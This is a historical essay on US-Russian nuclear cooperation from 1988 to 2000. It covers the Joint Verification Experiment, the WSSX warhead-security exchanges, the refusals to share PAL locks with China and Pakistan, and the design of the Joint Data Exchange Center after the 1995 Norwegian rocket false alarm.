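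At their Washington summit in June 1992 Bush and Yeltsin agreed to work on what they called a Global Protection System, together with their allies and other interested states. They set up a high-level group under Dennis Ross, the State Department's head of policy planning, and Georgy Mamedov, a Russian deputy foreign minister. It was to study three things:

1. a centre for sharing early warning information
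2. cooperation on missile defence technology
3. the legal basis for the system, including possible changes to existing treaties

The presidents did not say who would own the interceptors or who could order them to fire, and a jointly operated defence would have needed rules for both. If firing required the consent of both governments, either could have blocked it, and an interceptor has only minutes to reach its target. If each government could fire alone, the two would have had separate defences that exchanged information.

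The group met in Moscow in July and in Washington in September, and divided the work among experts. It soon ran into disagreement over the ABM Treaty, which had also divided Reagan and Gorbachev. The Bush administration wanted to loosen the treaty to allow more defence sites, freer testing and fewer limits on sensors. The Russians were willing to discuss a joint system but wanted to keep the treaty, which was their main protection against a large American defence if cooperation failed. Washington was asking Moscow, much as Reagan had asked Gorbachev, to relax a legal limit in exchange for a partnership that did not yet exist.

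Bush lost the election in November 1992, and the Clinton administration did not continue the talks. It cared more about defences against short-range missiles, which American troops had faced in the 1991 Gulf War. In May 1993 it ended SDI as a separate programme and renamed the office that ran it. In July it told Congress that it accepted the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which banned the tests in space that Reagan had refused to give up at Reykjavik. Later that year American and Russian negotiators turned to the narrower problem of where the treaty drew the line between defences against short-range and long-range missiles.

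Yeltsin was by then struggling with his own parliament, and he had little reason to press for a joint version of a system that Washington no longer planned to build. Neither government formally rejected the Global Protection System. Of the three subjects that Ross and Mamedov had been asked to study, only the warning centre later led to an agreement between the two countries, which they signed for the JDEC in June 2000.

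## Warhead security exchanges with Russia and refusals to China and Pakistan, 1988 to 2007

Bush and Yeltsin discussed a joint missile defence in 1992, but it was never built. In the same year, American and Russian weapons engineers began working together on keeping nuclear warheads safe in storage, in transit and during dismantling. Their governments formalized this work in 1994 through the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX), which lasted about ten years. China also asked for American help in the 1990s, as did Pakistan after its nuclear tests of 1998. Both wanted PALs, the coded locks that Washington had described to Moscow in the 1960s, but the United States did not provide them.

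### Measuring each other's explosions

The working relations behind WSSX began with two nuclear explosions in 1988. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it. The Reagan administration objected that it could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough from abroad. Distant seismic stations record how much an explosion shakes the ground, which depends on the rock as well as the bomb. From 1983, the administration therefore wanted instruments at the test site.

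Its preferred method, called CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, while equipment on the surface sent electrical pulses down it. Each pulse bounced back from the crushed end, and the time it took showed how much cable was left. A series of pulses showed how fast the shock was moving, and specialists who knew the rock could work out the yield from that. Distance and time both scale with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb eight times as powerful gives the same curve of shock distance against time, with both distance and time doubled.

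In 1987 the American and Soviet governments sent specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts that the two sides decided to settle the matter by setting off one explosion at each country's test site and having both countries measure each one. In June 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*, 34 American technicians were at the Soviet site and Soviet scientists were preparing in Nevada. The Nevada explosion was on 17 August, and the Soviet one, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, was on 14 September.

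In a statement issued that day, held by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House claimed that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive. The White House was not neutral, since CORRTEX was its own method, and many seismologists thought distant stations could do nearly as well with proper calibration. But the experiment settled the dispute over verification, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

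Soviet specialists realised that the cables used to measure the yield would also pick up electromagnetic signals from the explosion, which might reveal something about the bomb. Evgeny Avrorin, a leading Soviet weapons scientist, recalls in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023) that at first they could hardly explain their concern without disclosing the secret. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which was not needed to measure the yield.

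Several of the people involved met again in the 1990s. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, later became Russia's minister of atomic energy and signed WSSX. Paul White, who had met Soviet scientists at the Geneva talks, became the Los Alamos laboratory's main contact with the Russians in 1992. By then each side knew whom to contact, and both had practice working close to secrets without revealing them. Participants may credit friendship with more than it achieved, though, and one of them, Rodion Voznyuk, remembers expecting the experiment to be a one-off whose importance would fade.

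### An agreement on warheads

As the Soviet Union broke up, thousands of warheads urgently needed to be moved back to Russia, and many of them had to be dismantled. In late November 1991, Mikhailov came to Washington and asked for emergency equipment and containers to store plutonium. A year later, on the sidelines of a meeting at Los Alamos about a storage site, Russian specialists asked to discuss dismantlement. They said the work was going to plan but might run into problems that some cooperation could help with.

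Washington was slow to answer. Sandia, the American laboratory that designs most non-nuclear warhead parts, went ahead with seminars at its own expense and with the State Department's permission. By the end of September 1993, the American laboratories had 40 small projects under way with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in all. The two governments then agreed on a text after only three short rounds of negotiation in 1994.

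The U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) allowed the two sides to exchange only unclassified information. Either could mark its information as sensitive, and the other then had to limit who saw it and keep it from third countries. The work covered three subjects:

1. safety and security while warheads were being dismantled
2. protecting warheads and their parts "through external means"
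3. reviewing published material about warhead design and recommending what should be publishable

The third subject reflected a shared interest, since neither country wanted other states or terrorists to learn how to build a bomb. A steering committee from both countries' energy and defence ministries had to approve the programme by consensus, so either side could stop a project it disliked. Another clause barred a government from suing over damage caused by information it had received. Without that protection, an engineer might have hesitated to give safety advice about the other country's warheads.

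Some of the help was simple. At a workshop in the Russian weapons city of Sarov in June 2000, Americans from the Livermore laboratory described how they used a common solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, to remove explosive that had stuck to other warhead parts. The Russians announced that the United States "has given us a gift". They could use the idea immediately, and the Americans did not have to describe the warhead they had used it on.

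Other requests failed. Mikhailov left a meeting with the American energy secretary believing that the United States would supply fast computers, which would have helped Russia maintain its warheads without testing them. The State and Commerce Departments refused to allow their export, and the Russians resented the refusal for years.

### TOBOS and the limits on each side

The most ambitious project used sensors to monitor warheads in their containers. Russian weapons institutes and companies designed a system called AMIS, which tracked the condition of a warhead in storage or on the road. Sandia developed its own system, the T-1. Each side sent the other a system to test, and the tests showed that both worked and performed similar functions.

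The next project, TOBOS, took the Russian system to its future users, the officers of the 12th GUMO, the Russian defence ministry directorate that looks after nuclear warheads. They offered test sites at a ministry research centre in the north of Saint Petersburg, where engineers tried versions for storage buildings, vehicles and trains. Andrey Sviridov, who worked on the project at a Russian institute, says the ministry later introduced some of the technology at its own facilities. Few other exchanges of the period reached the Russian military's daily work.

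According to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the Russians would not accept American equipment or American markings on the system. Their refusal was sensible, because a monitor has to track where a warhead is and whether somebody has moved it, and a hidden transmitter would have given the United States that location for targeting. The Russians had been willing to test a T-1 in a laboratory, where it could not reveal anything about their forces, but using one on real warheads carried that risk.

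The Americans would not disclose their computer code or the limits of their system's performance. Knowing those limits would have helped anyone trying to get past it. If a sensor ignores movements below a certain size, for example, a thief who knows the threshold can move the container slowly enough to escape notice. The Americans protected their own weapons with similar technology, so disclosure could have made those weapons less secure.

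They worked around both restrictions partly through what Ding calls "negative guidance", in which an engineer could tell a colleague that an approach would not work without saying what his own country did instead. For example, if the Russians planned to use a seal that failed in severe cold, an American who had seen such a seal fail could advise them to drop it. The Russians could then get a replacement from their own suppliers. They would save months of testing and still know every part of the finished system.

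If only four designs are possible and an engineer rules out three, he has revealed the fourth. Negative guidance is therefore safest when there are many possible answers, or when the right answer is not secret and the other side only needs to avoid wasting time. It also depends on trust, because a dishonest engineer could steer a rival away from a design that worked. The Russians could test the advice, but testing everything would have taken up most of the time the advice saved.

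### How WSSX ended

The agreement came into force on 1 June 1995, and the two governments renewed it in 2000. Ding's account has the programme running until 2007, while participants say the agreement expired in 2005. The earlier date fits the agreement's five-year terms, and the later one probably reflects when the work wound down. Sandia had no new projects by 2006 and finished the old ones by 2009.

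At the renewal, the governments added dismantlement to the programme in wording that White calls deliberately ambiguous. The laboratories then began studying how one country might confirm that the other had destroyed a warhead. This moved the programme into arms control and closer to secret information. Russian authorities rejected some of the proposals, including computer modelling of dismantlement. More laboratories also joined, and several American participants thought the programme had lost its focus on safety. The two governments have never used the new verification methods.

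After 11 September 2001 the laboratories also took on more than 36 projects against nuclear terrorism, so they still had concerns in common. But in 2003, two years before the renewal was due, Russian politicians told their institutes not to sign new contracts. In 2006 the American side proposed extra documents on liability and intellectual property, and the lawyers were still arguing two years later. Olga Vorontsova, who worked on the programme at Sarov, thinks it had exhausted its original purpose, but she says it had shown that rivals could cooperate on sensitive matters "in the absence of political friendship".

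### China's request

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, took part in exchanges with both Russia and China. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, power and security that was eager to learn from the Americans. Chinese weapons scientists began asking for help with permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear warheads, in 1990. By then they could read about the general idea in the open literature, but they lacked a modern lock that could resist a skilled thief, and American designers kept the details of such locks secret.

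The request divided American officials. A Chinese missile launched without orders could have killed as many Americans as a Soviet one, so the argument for helping was much the same as in the 1960s. But explaining an advanced lock might have taught the Chinese something about American warheads. In the mid-1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories began a modest exchange on verification and guarding nuclear material, but it did not lead to help with PALs.

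In a report published in May 1999, a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing design information on the most advanced American warheads and presented scientific contacts as an opportunity for spying. A group of scholars at Stanford disputed much of the report's evidence, but afterward no administration could easily have given China part of a nuclear weapon, even a lock. The laboratory exchange ended too. China also had a reason to break off contact that month, because American aircraft had bombed its embassy in Belgrade, which the US government said was a mistake.

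The United States and China resumed cooperation in the 2000s, but on civil nuclear material rather than warheads. In January 2011 they agreed to set up a Center of Excellence near Beijing, where specialists could train and test equipment for guarding, counting and detecting such material. It opened in 2016. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford's work with Chinese agencies from 2014 to 2020, which was partly about keeping nuclear material from terrorists. Strategic competition has since derailed the official work, according to NTI (2026), an American nuclear security organisation. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

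### Pakistan and the hidden switch

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and was soon interested in PALs. The matter became more urgent after the attacks of September 2001 because American officials worried that extremists might obtain a Pakistani weapon. But many Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch that let Washington disable their weapons. The United States would have had the strongest reason to use such a switch during a crisis with India, when Pakistan would most want its weapons to work.

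Neither promises nor an ordinary inspection could remove this fear. Some PALs are designed to be able to disable a weapon, so Pakistani engineers would have had to make sure that nobody outside Pakistan could trigger this, for instance by radio or with a second code. To check, they would have needed the full circuit diagrams and software, and even then they might have missed something inside a chip. The United States was not willing to give them those designs, so it could not try to prove that the lock was harmless.

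Pakistan could also have avoided the danger by building its own lock with American advice, much as the Russians had built AMIS. But that would have required discussing the firing systems of its warheads with American engineers, and Pakistan would not even tell the United States where all its weapons were.

The United States instead helped to protect the places where Pakistan kept its weapons and material. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that Washington had secretly spent almost $100 million on this over six years. The money bought equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles, fencing and detectors, and paid for training Pakistani personnel in the United States. The Pakistanis were reluctant to show how or where they used the equipment, so the Americans could not be sure what they had paid for. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have code locks of Pakistani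 design, a claim outsiders cannot check.

### Ding's explanation and its rivals

Ding argues that complex technology is harder to share than simple technology. A government can share a simple device by explaining the idea, because a competent rival can work out the rest. A complex device also depends on skills and habits that engineers rarely write down, so sharing it takes long contact between specialists. If two countries lack such contact already, they will find it hard to cooperate, however much they both want to. RAND draws the similar policy lesson that contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later.

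He tests this on four cases:

| Case | Technology in question | Earlier contact between weapons scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | An early, simple lock | Very little | Washington shared the idea |
| Russia, from 1994 | Ways to protect and monitor warheads | Joint work since 1988 | Long technical cooperation |
| China, 1990–99 | An advanced lock | Visits, then a modest exchange | No lock |
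| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | An advanced lock | Almost none | No lock, but help with guarding sites |

The pattern is consistent with this explanation, and participants' recollections support the part about contact. Vorontsova says the earlier exchanges assured her institute that such meetings would not leak secrets and that neither side had a critical advantage in its designs. White thinks repeated meetings made WSSX possible. Voznyuk adds that the workshops let Russian security officials see scientists talking without breaking any rules, which private friendships could not have done.

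Russia's case is less comparable to the other two than the table suggests. China and Pakistan wanted a device inside the warhead, while WSSX dealt largely with containers, transport, dismantling and other protection from outside. Pakistan also received help with protection from outside, although it had had almost no earlier contact with American weapons scientists. The device's location may therefore explain the refusals as much as its complexity does. A fence or a container monitor reveals little about how a bomb works, and if it fails, the owner can still detonate the bomb.

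Contact between specialists was also not enough to sustain WSSX. The Americans and Russians knew each other far better in 2005 than in 1994, but their governments let the agreement lapse. Ding's theory explains how technical cooperation becomes possible better than it explains how long it lasts.

The Soviet collapse is the strongest rival explanation for WSSX. It frightened Washington into paying for the safety of Russian warheads, and it left the Russian laboratories desperate for money. Yuri Barmakov, who ran one of the institutes, says his colleagues' first motives were "curiosity and materialistic interest". Voznyuk denies that money was the main reason. But the cooperation shrank as Russia recovered in the 2000s, as one would expect if the collapse had sustained it. Neither China nor Pakistan went through anything similar. The collapse cannot explain the 1988 experiment, but that was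 a way to verify a treaty and did not help the Soviet Union protect its weapons.

Domestic politics explains the end of the Chinese case well. It is also a problem for Ding, because the Cox report attacked the contacts that his theory requires. Longer cooperation gives engineers time to build trust, but it also gives critics at home more meetings to be suspicious of. Sandia had seen this danger with Russia, when its director declined an invitation to join the first visit there by American laboratory directors, partly because the laboratories already had enemies in Congress.

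The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises Russia and China as nuclear weapon states but not Pakistan, and it forbids members to help any other state make or acquire nuclear weapons. American lawyers could reasonably worry that a lock for a Pakistani bomb counted as such help, but the treaty gave Washington no similar reason to refuse China. American secrecy law covered advanced PALs regardless of which country asked for them, and WSSX avoided this problem by sharing only unclassified information. Lawyers might have found a similar way to give China some help if their political superiors had wanted one.

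Officials also feared that locks would encourage riskier deployment. China and Pakistan were both thought to keep many warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, and with a reliable lock they might have put the two together. This is a good reason to refuse a PAL but not a container monitor, which does nothing to make a weapon readier to use. The same fear had not stopped the Kennedy administration from telling Moscow about PALs, though it may have added to American reluctance in the 1990s.

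Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. The American government made the decision in all of them, and the conditions varied together. Russia had the longest contact with American scientists, the worst collapse and the least intimate request, while Pakistan had the least contact and the weakest legal position. A country with long technical contact, no economic crisis and a request for an advanced lock would be a much better test, but none of the four fits that description. Ding's claim about simple devices rests on one case, the disclosures of the 1960s.

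## The design of the Joint Data Exchange Center, 1995 to 2000

The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) helped to protect Russian warheads from theft and accidents, but it could not stop a leader from launching them in response to a false alarm. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars mistook a research rocket for a possible American missile. In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to open the Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work the same shifts, watching for missile launches. Critics doubted that Russia would believe American data in a crisis.

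### The rocket from Andøya

NASA and Norwegian scientists launched the rocket shortly before sunrise from Andøya, an island off the coast of Norway, to study the northern lights. Many research rockets had flown from there, but this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII, looked different on radar. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out what the Russian operators would have seen. The first two stages dropped away below the radar's horizon. The burnt-out third stage coasted into view behind the rocket, much as the discarded first stage would have on a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines. The fourth stage climbed at about the speed and height of a Trident on its second stage, and the nosecone came off at a similar point.

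The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high above that path could have blinded Russian radars to a larger attack. A Trident missile fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected it. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each received a briefcase for communicating about a nuclear launch. The Russians followed the rocket for roughly ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, and then ended the alert. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but according to The Independent, Moscow later explained that the notice had gone to "the wrong department".

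Experts disagree about how close the incident came to war. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000), Yeltsin came within eight minutes of ordering a counterattack. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) expresses some doubt about that claim. The Congressional Budget Office's *Improving Russia's Access to Early-Warning Information* (1998) reports that many American analysts feared a repeat during a political crisis, while Russian analysts thought the episode proved that their system worked, since nobody had fired.

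The more alarming claims go beyond the evidence. Russia has never released an official account, and the open briefcase shows only that Yeltsin could have given an order, not that he nearly did. Relations with Washington were fairly good, and a single rocket heading out to sea was an unlikely way to start a war. Russian satellites were probably also watching the American missile fields and would have shown that nothing had left them, as Forden and his co-authors inferred from the state of the satellites at the time. But the satellites could not reliably detect missiles fired from submarines, which may explain why the alert lasted so long. During a serious crisis, the same radar track would have been much harder to dismiss.

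### Fewer eyes in space

The satellites that helped in 1995 were soon failing. The main group, Oko, had nine slots in long, narrow orbits that carried each satellite in turn high over northern Europe. From there, the American missile fields lay at the edge of its view of the Earth, so a rising missile would appear against black space. This angle reduced but did not eliminate the glare of sunlight reflected from clouds, which had caused the Soviet false alarm of September 1983.

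By September 1998 Russia had six of these satellites left. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that they covered the American missile fields for less than 17 hours a day, and possibly much less, because most of the older ones had drifted far from their proper orbits. A second group of satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the Equator, was meant to watch other areas, including parts of the oceans. By early 2000 only one of them worked, and it dated from 1992. The radar network also had gaps. Russia had lost an important station in Latvia, and no radar covered one of the approaches from the Pacific, so a Trident missile fired from there might have reached Moscow without warning.

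The Americans knew from experience that a second source of information could expose a false alarm. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a warning computer, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. American leaders checked the raw data from their satellites, which showed no launches, and the alarm ended. In 2000, a Russian officer who saw a suspicious radar track would often have had no working satellite to check it against.

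On 2 September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced in Moscow that their countries would share information on missile launches. Steinbruner (2001), in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, recalls that the two governments had prepared very little and that neither president was in a strong position. Clinton was facing impeachment, and Yeltsin was in poor health and losing influence. The presidents left the details to later talks, which stopped in the spring of 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo and Russia objected strongly.

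### New Year in Colorado

The Year 2000 computer problem got the two militaries talking again. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and nobody could be certain what they would do when 1999 became 2000. Experts worried that a faulty satellite component, radar or computer might falsely signal an attack, though few thought a missile might launch itself. *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* (Kozaryn, 1999) reported that the two defence ministers agreed on 13 September 1999 to set up a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability. It was at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, near the main American warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain.

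Steinbruner reports that eighteen Russian officers worked there from 21 December to 16 January, while the Jamestown Foundation counted nineteen over the New Year. The round-the-clock watch began on 30 December, according to The Washington Times (1999), so the first days were presumably for training. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. If a missile was launched, the officers would discuss it and the Russians could tell Moscow over a secure telephone line. Washington had also promised to tell the Russians about other events that might cause alarm, such as aircraft straying across a border.

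Before midnight on New Year's Eve, the crews saw three Scuds, short-range missiles that Russia was firing at Chechnya. The centre was supposed to monitor only launches of 500 kilometres or more, and the Scuds flew much shorter distances. In Nextgov's *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud* (1999), American officials explained that the firing was part of the war and had nothing to do with computers. No unexpected missile launch followed anywhere in the world.

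The experiment showed that Russian and American officers could share a watch, and it produced procedures that the JDEC could reuse. The officers also tested a secure website where each country could post its planned rocket launches. But all the electronic data came from the American side. Russia offered only to pass on information by telephone. It would not connect its own warning system, perhaps because it did not want the Americans to learn how badly the system had decayed. There was no false alarm or crisis during the two weeks, so nobody found out whether the Russian government would have believed the American data.

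### Two heads and six crews

Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Russia's new president, signed the JDEC memorandum in Moscow on 4 June 2000. Washington File's *U.S.-Russian Joint Warning Center on Missile Launches* (2000) describes it as the first agreement on a permanent joint operation by American and Russian military personnel. Under the terms in the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), each country would appoint a head of the centre. The two heads would have equal rights, run the centre's daily work together and share responsibility for the results.

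The planned staff consisted of 16 Americans and 81 Russians:

| Staff | American | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and deputies | 2 | 3 |
| Duty officers, in six crews | 12 | 12 |
| Communications and computer technicians | 2 | 4 |
| Guards, electricians, cooks and cleaners | 0 | 62 |

Almost all of the difference in numbers came from the guards and other support staff, whom the host country would provide. Two American and two Russian officers would keep watch on each shift. The site was a former school in Moscow, which the two governments were expected to convert for $7 million, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center*. Neither country could put its flag or other state symbols on the outside wall.

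Each country's own warning system would first process what its satellites and radars had detected, and then send a report to the centre. A Pentagon official explained that Russian data would go to a Russian display and American data to an American one, so that officers from both countries could look at the two and compare them by eye. Each report of a ballistic missile would have up to seven fields:

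1. time of launch, to the minute
2. place of launch, to the minute of latitude and longitude
3. general type of missile
4. direction of flight, to the degree
5. area of impact, in a format still to be agreed
6. estimated time of impact, to the minute
7. whether there was one launch or several

These were the same seven facts that the officers in Colorado had been ready to share. Reports on space launches would leave out the impact data. The sender would not say whether a satellite or a radar had detected the launch, because that information could show an enemy which sensors were watching a place and how quickly they worked.

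Withholding the source protected both warning systems but made the reports less useful. Steinbruner pointed out that the reports would give no margin of error, so Russian officers could not easily tell whether a small difference from their own data mattered. The figures were also coarse. A long-range missile travels at about 7 kilometres a second, or some 420 kilometres in a minute. Rounding its direction to the nearest degree could shift its expected track by about 50 kilometres at a distance of 8,000. The report would say whether there were several launches, but it would not give the exact number of missiles or their targets, which a commander under attack would want to know.

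The memorandum planned to extend the reports in three phases:

| Phase | Launches that each country would report |
|---|---|
| I | American and Russian long-range missiles based on land, submarine missiles with a range over 600 km and, with rare exceptions, space launch vehicles |
| II | Also other American and Russian ballistic missiles with a range over 1,500 km or a peak height over 500 km |
| III | Also some launches by other countries, mainly those heading over or towards American or Russian territory, and any that the other side might misinterpret |

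Work was to begin a year after the signing, with a test period of up to 100 days before Phase I. The two heads could recommend moving to the next phase, but a Joint Commission of more senior officials would decide, and both countries had to agree. No phase had a fixed date, although the Pentagon official expected to reach the third within a few months of completing the first.

The two governments would each pay half the cost of setting up and running the centre. The memorandum took effect on signature for a term of ten years, which they could extend by five years at a time. Either could leave with six months' notice. A separate statement made all spending subject to available funds and all equipment transfers subject to national export laws. The governments left taxes and liability for later talks.

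The JDEC would have combined an exchange of processed data with co-staffing, but without requiring joint consent to anything either government did with its weapons. A Russian officer could ask an American colleague about a launch, but could not delay it or lower an American alert. An American officer could tell the Russians that an alarm was false, but Moscow did not have to wait for him, or consult the centre at all, before retaliating. Either government could hold up the centre's next phase by refusing consent in the Joint Commission, but that gave it no power over the other's forces.

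### Notice before a launch

The JDEC's reports would describe launches that had already happened. On 16 December 2000 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, signed a companion agreement in Brussels, under which their countries would also announce launches in advance. The JDEC would collect these notices. The two countries already announced launches of long-range ballistic missiles through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, but the new agreement covered many more kinds of rocket.

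*U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal* (Bleek, 2001) reports the terms as an American official described them. Each country would have to give notice of any launch of a ballistic missile with a range or maximum altitude above 500 kilometres, but could exempt launches in combat. It would normally announce space launches too, but could make exceptions for reasons such as national security. Notice would be voluntary for satellites brought down from orbit and for space experiments that might disturb warning radars. The combat exemption meant that the agreement gave no protection against a deliberate attack, though a country would not have announced such an attack even without the exemption.

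Both governments planned to invite other countries to join. The Russian Foreign Ministry, in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000), said the system would have room for 200 users and might help build a worldwide arrangement against the spread of missiles. A similar arrangement, the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, developed separately. Its members promise to announce their launches. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) counts 145 members, but China, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined.

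### The 1995 rocket under the new rules

The Black Brant was the main reason for much of this work, so it makes a fair test of the design. If it had flown after the JDEC opened, the rules for reporting it would have depended on whose rocket it was and what kind.

Under the memorandum, a rocket belonged to a country if its government, or a company or other body under its laws, owned, possessed or controlled it. NASA launched this one, so it was probably American even though it took off from Norway. It counted as a ballistic missile, a term that covered any missile on a ballistic path for most of its flight, whether or not it was a weapon. It was not an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile, because the memorandum defined those as weapons. It might also have been a space launch vehicle, defined as a rocket for delivering an object "into earth orbit or outer space". It never went into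 orbit, but it carried its instruments to a height of 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, and the memorandum did not define where outer space began.

| If the rocket counted as | Duty to report its launch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An American space launch vehicle | From Phase I | Phase I covered nearly all American space launches |
| An American ballistic missile | From Phase II | It rose above 500 km |
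| A Norwegian space launch vehicle | From Phase III | A line due north from Andøya crosses the Pole and reaches Alaska |
| A Norwegian ballistic missile | From Phase III, but only if the Americans thought Russia might misinterpret it | It did not fly over Russia or the United States |

The second row is the most natural reading, because most people would not call a research rocket that falls back to Earth a space launcher. On that reading, the JDEC would have had no duty in Phase I to report the kind of launch that had prompted its creation. In Phase II, the rocket's height would have made the launch reportable. Its range probably would not have, because it was flying towards Svalbard, only about 1,000 kilometres away.

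The Americans would also have had to detect the rocket. They probably would have, since their satellites reportedly saw every Scud that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1991. The harder question is whether the report would have arrived in time. The memorandum asked for reports "in a time frame that is near real time, if possible", without setting a limit in minutes. Russian leaders would have had perhaps 6 to 10 minutes to decide after an alarm, the range that the Los Angeles Times gives for both countries. The other times in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much depends on the delay:

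| Event | Minutes after launch if reporting is fast | Minutes after launch if reporting is slow |
|---|---|---|
| American satellite sees the rocket | 1 | 1 |
| Russian radar raises the alarm | 2 | 2 |
| Processed report appears at the JDEC | 3 | 7 |
| Russian officers pass it to their command | 4 | 9 |
| Russian leaders must decide | 8 to 12 | 8 to 12 |

Moscow would have had the American report for at least four minutes before it had to decide if reporting was fast, but for three minutes at most if reporting was slow, and in the worst case the report would have arrived a minute too late. Processing the data protected American secrets, but each minute of processing left Moscow one minute less to use the report.

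A report that arrived in time would have been quite useful. It would have placed the launch on Andøya, whereas a Trident would have come from a submarine at sea. A minute of latitude is less than 2 kilometres, so the report's format was precise enough to distinguish the island from open ocean, if the satellite's estimate was that precise. The report would also have shown a single rocket flying north. Russian officers could have checked the direction against their own radar, which would have given them some reason to believe the rest of the report. They would still have worried that more missiles were coming, and the JDEC could have eased that worry only by reporting no further launches.

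The December agreement would have handled this case better. The rocket went almost three times as high as the 500-kilometre threshold, so the United States would have had to announce the launch in advance if the rocket counted as an American ballistic missile. A notice held at the JDEC, unlike Norway's in 1995, would have been available to the Russian officers who watched for missiles, and they could have recognised the launch as soon as they saw where it came from.

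### Whose data Moscow would believe

The physicist Geoffrey Forden, who had helped reconstruct the 1995 alarm, became the best-known critic of the design. Writing for the Cato Institute, he called the JDEC "inherently ineffective" because the Russians might not believe American warning data. He wanted the United States to help Russia build up its own satellites instead. Forden and his colleagues had already raised the problem of trust in their joint article, and it applied equally to the mixed crisis staffs proposed in the 1980s. The Congressional Budget Office raised the same doubt in 1998, but not independently, since Forden worked there and was its contact for the study.

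A hypothetical example shows why the source of a reassurance matters. Suppose that radar raises an alarm during a crisis, and Russian leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is real. The Americans then report that they have launched nothing. They would certainly say this if the alarm were false, and the Russians think there is a 50 per cent chance that they would also say it during a real attack. The report therefore lowers the chance of an attack from 10 per cent to about 5. If the Russians believed that the Americans would always lie during an attack, the report would not change their estimate at all. Now suppose that the Russians instead have their own satellite, which always shows no launches in a false alarm and misses a real attack 5 per cent of the time. If it shows no launches, the chance of an attack falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6.

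The two sources would matter less in calmer times, because Russian leaders would already doubt the alarm. But Forden was mainly worried about a crisis, when they would most need reassurance but be especially unwilling to accept it from Americans.

The Congressional Budget Office compared five ways to help, with their costs from 1999 to 2003:

| Form of help | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Send Russia filtered American data | $5 million | Moscow might not believe it |
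| Let Russia buy Western sensors and processors | $1 million | Russia might lack the money to use them |
| Also pay the Russian scientists | $60 million | New satellites could take up to five years |
| Pay for the whole satellite system | $1,340 million | The cost |
| Fund joint research on future satellites | $190 million | No new satellite for at least ten years |

The quickest forms of help gave Russia the least control over the result, and so the least reason to trust it. A cheaper option emerged after the study. Russia had built seven satellites but not launched them, and the United States could have paid about $200 million to launch them. The satellites would have watched the American missile fields all day, but not the oceans, so they could not have ruled out a Trident attack.

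Russian satellites had caused the false alarm of 1983, and some specialists think that adding sensors to a warning system adds new ways for it to fail. Americans also worried that Russia might use Western sensors in weapons or learn from them how to evade American satellites. Despite these concerns, Forden's plan dealt with trust more directly than the JDEC did. A later RAND study, summarised by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, also recommended that Washington encourage Russia to invest in its own early warning.

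Steinbruner objected instead that the JDEC's filtered reports left out too much, and that in a crisis the missing details might themselves look suspicious. If Russian commanders had come to rely on the centre and it then failed them during a confrontation, they could be in more danger than if it had never existed. He thought both countries should share the raw signals from their sensors and their methods of interpreting them, so that both would learn of any launch at the same moment and in the same detail. This would have been much harder to agree, because it would have exposed the strengths and limits of American sensors and, as he acknowledged, removed each country's ability to surprise the other with a missile attack.

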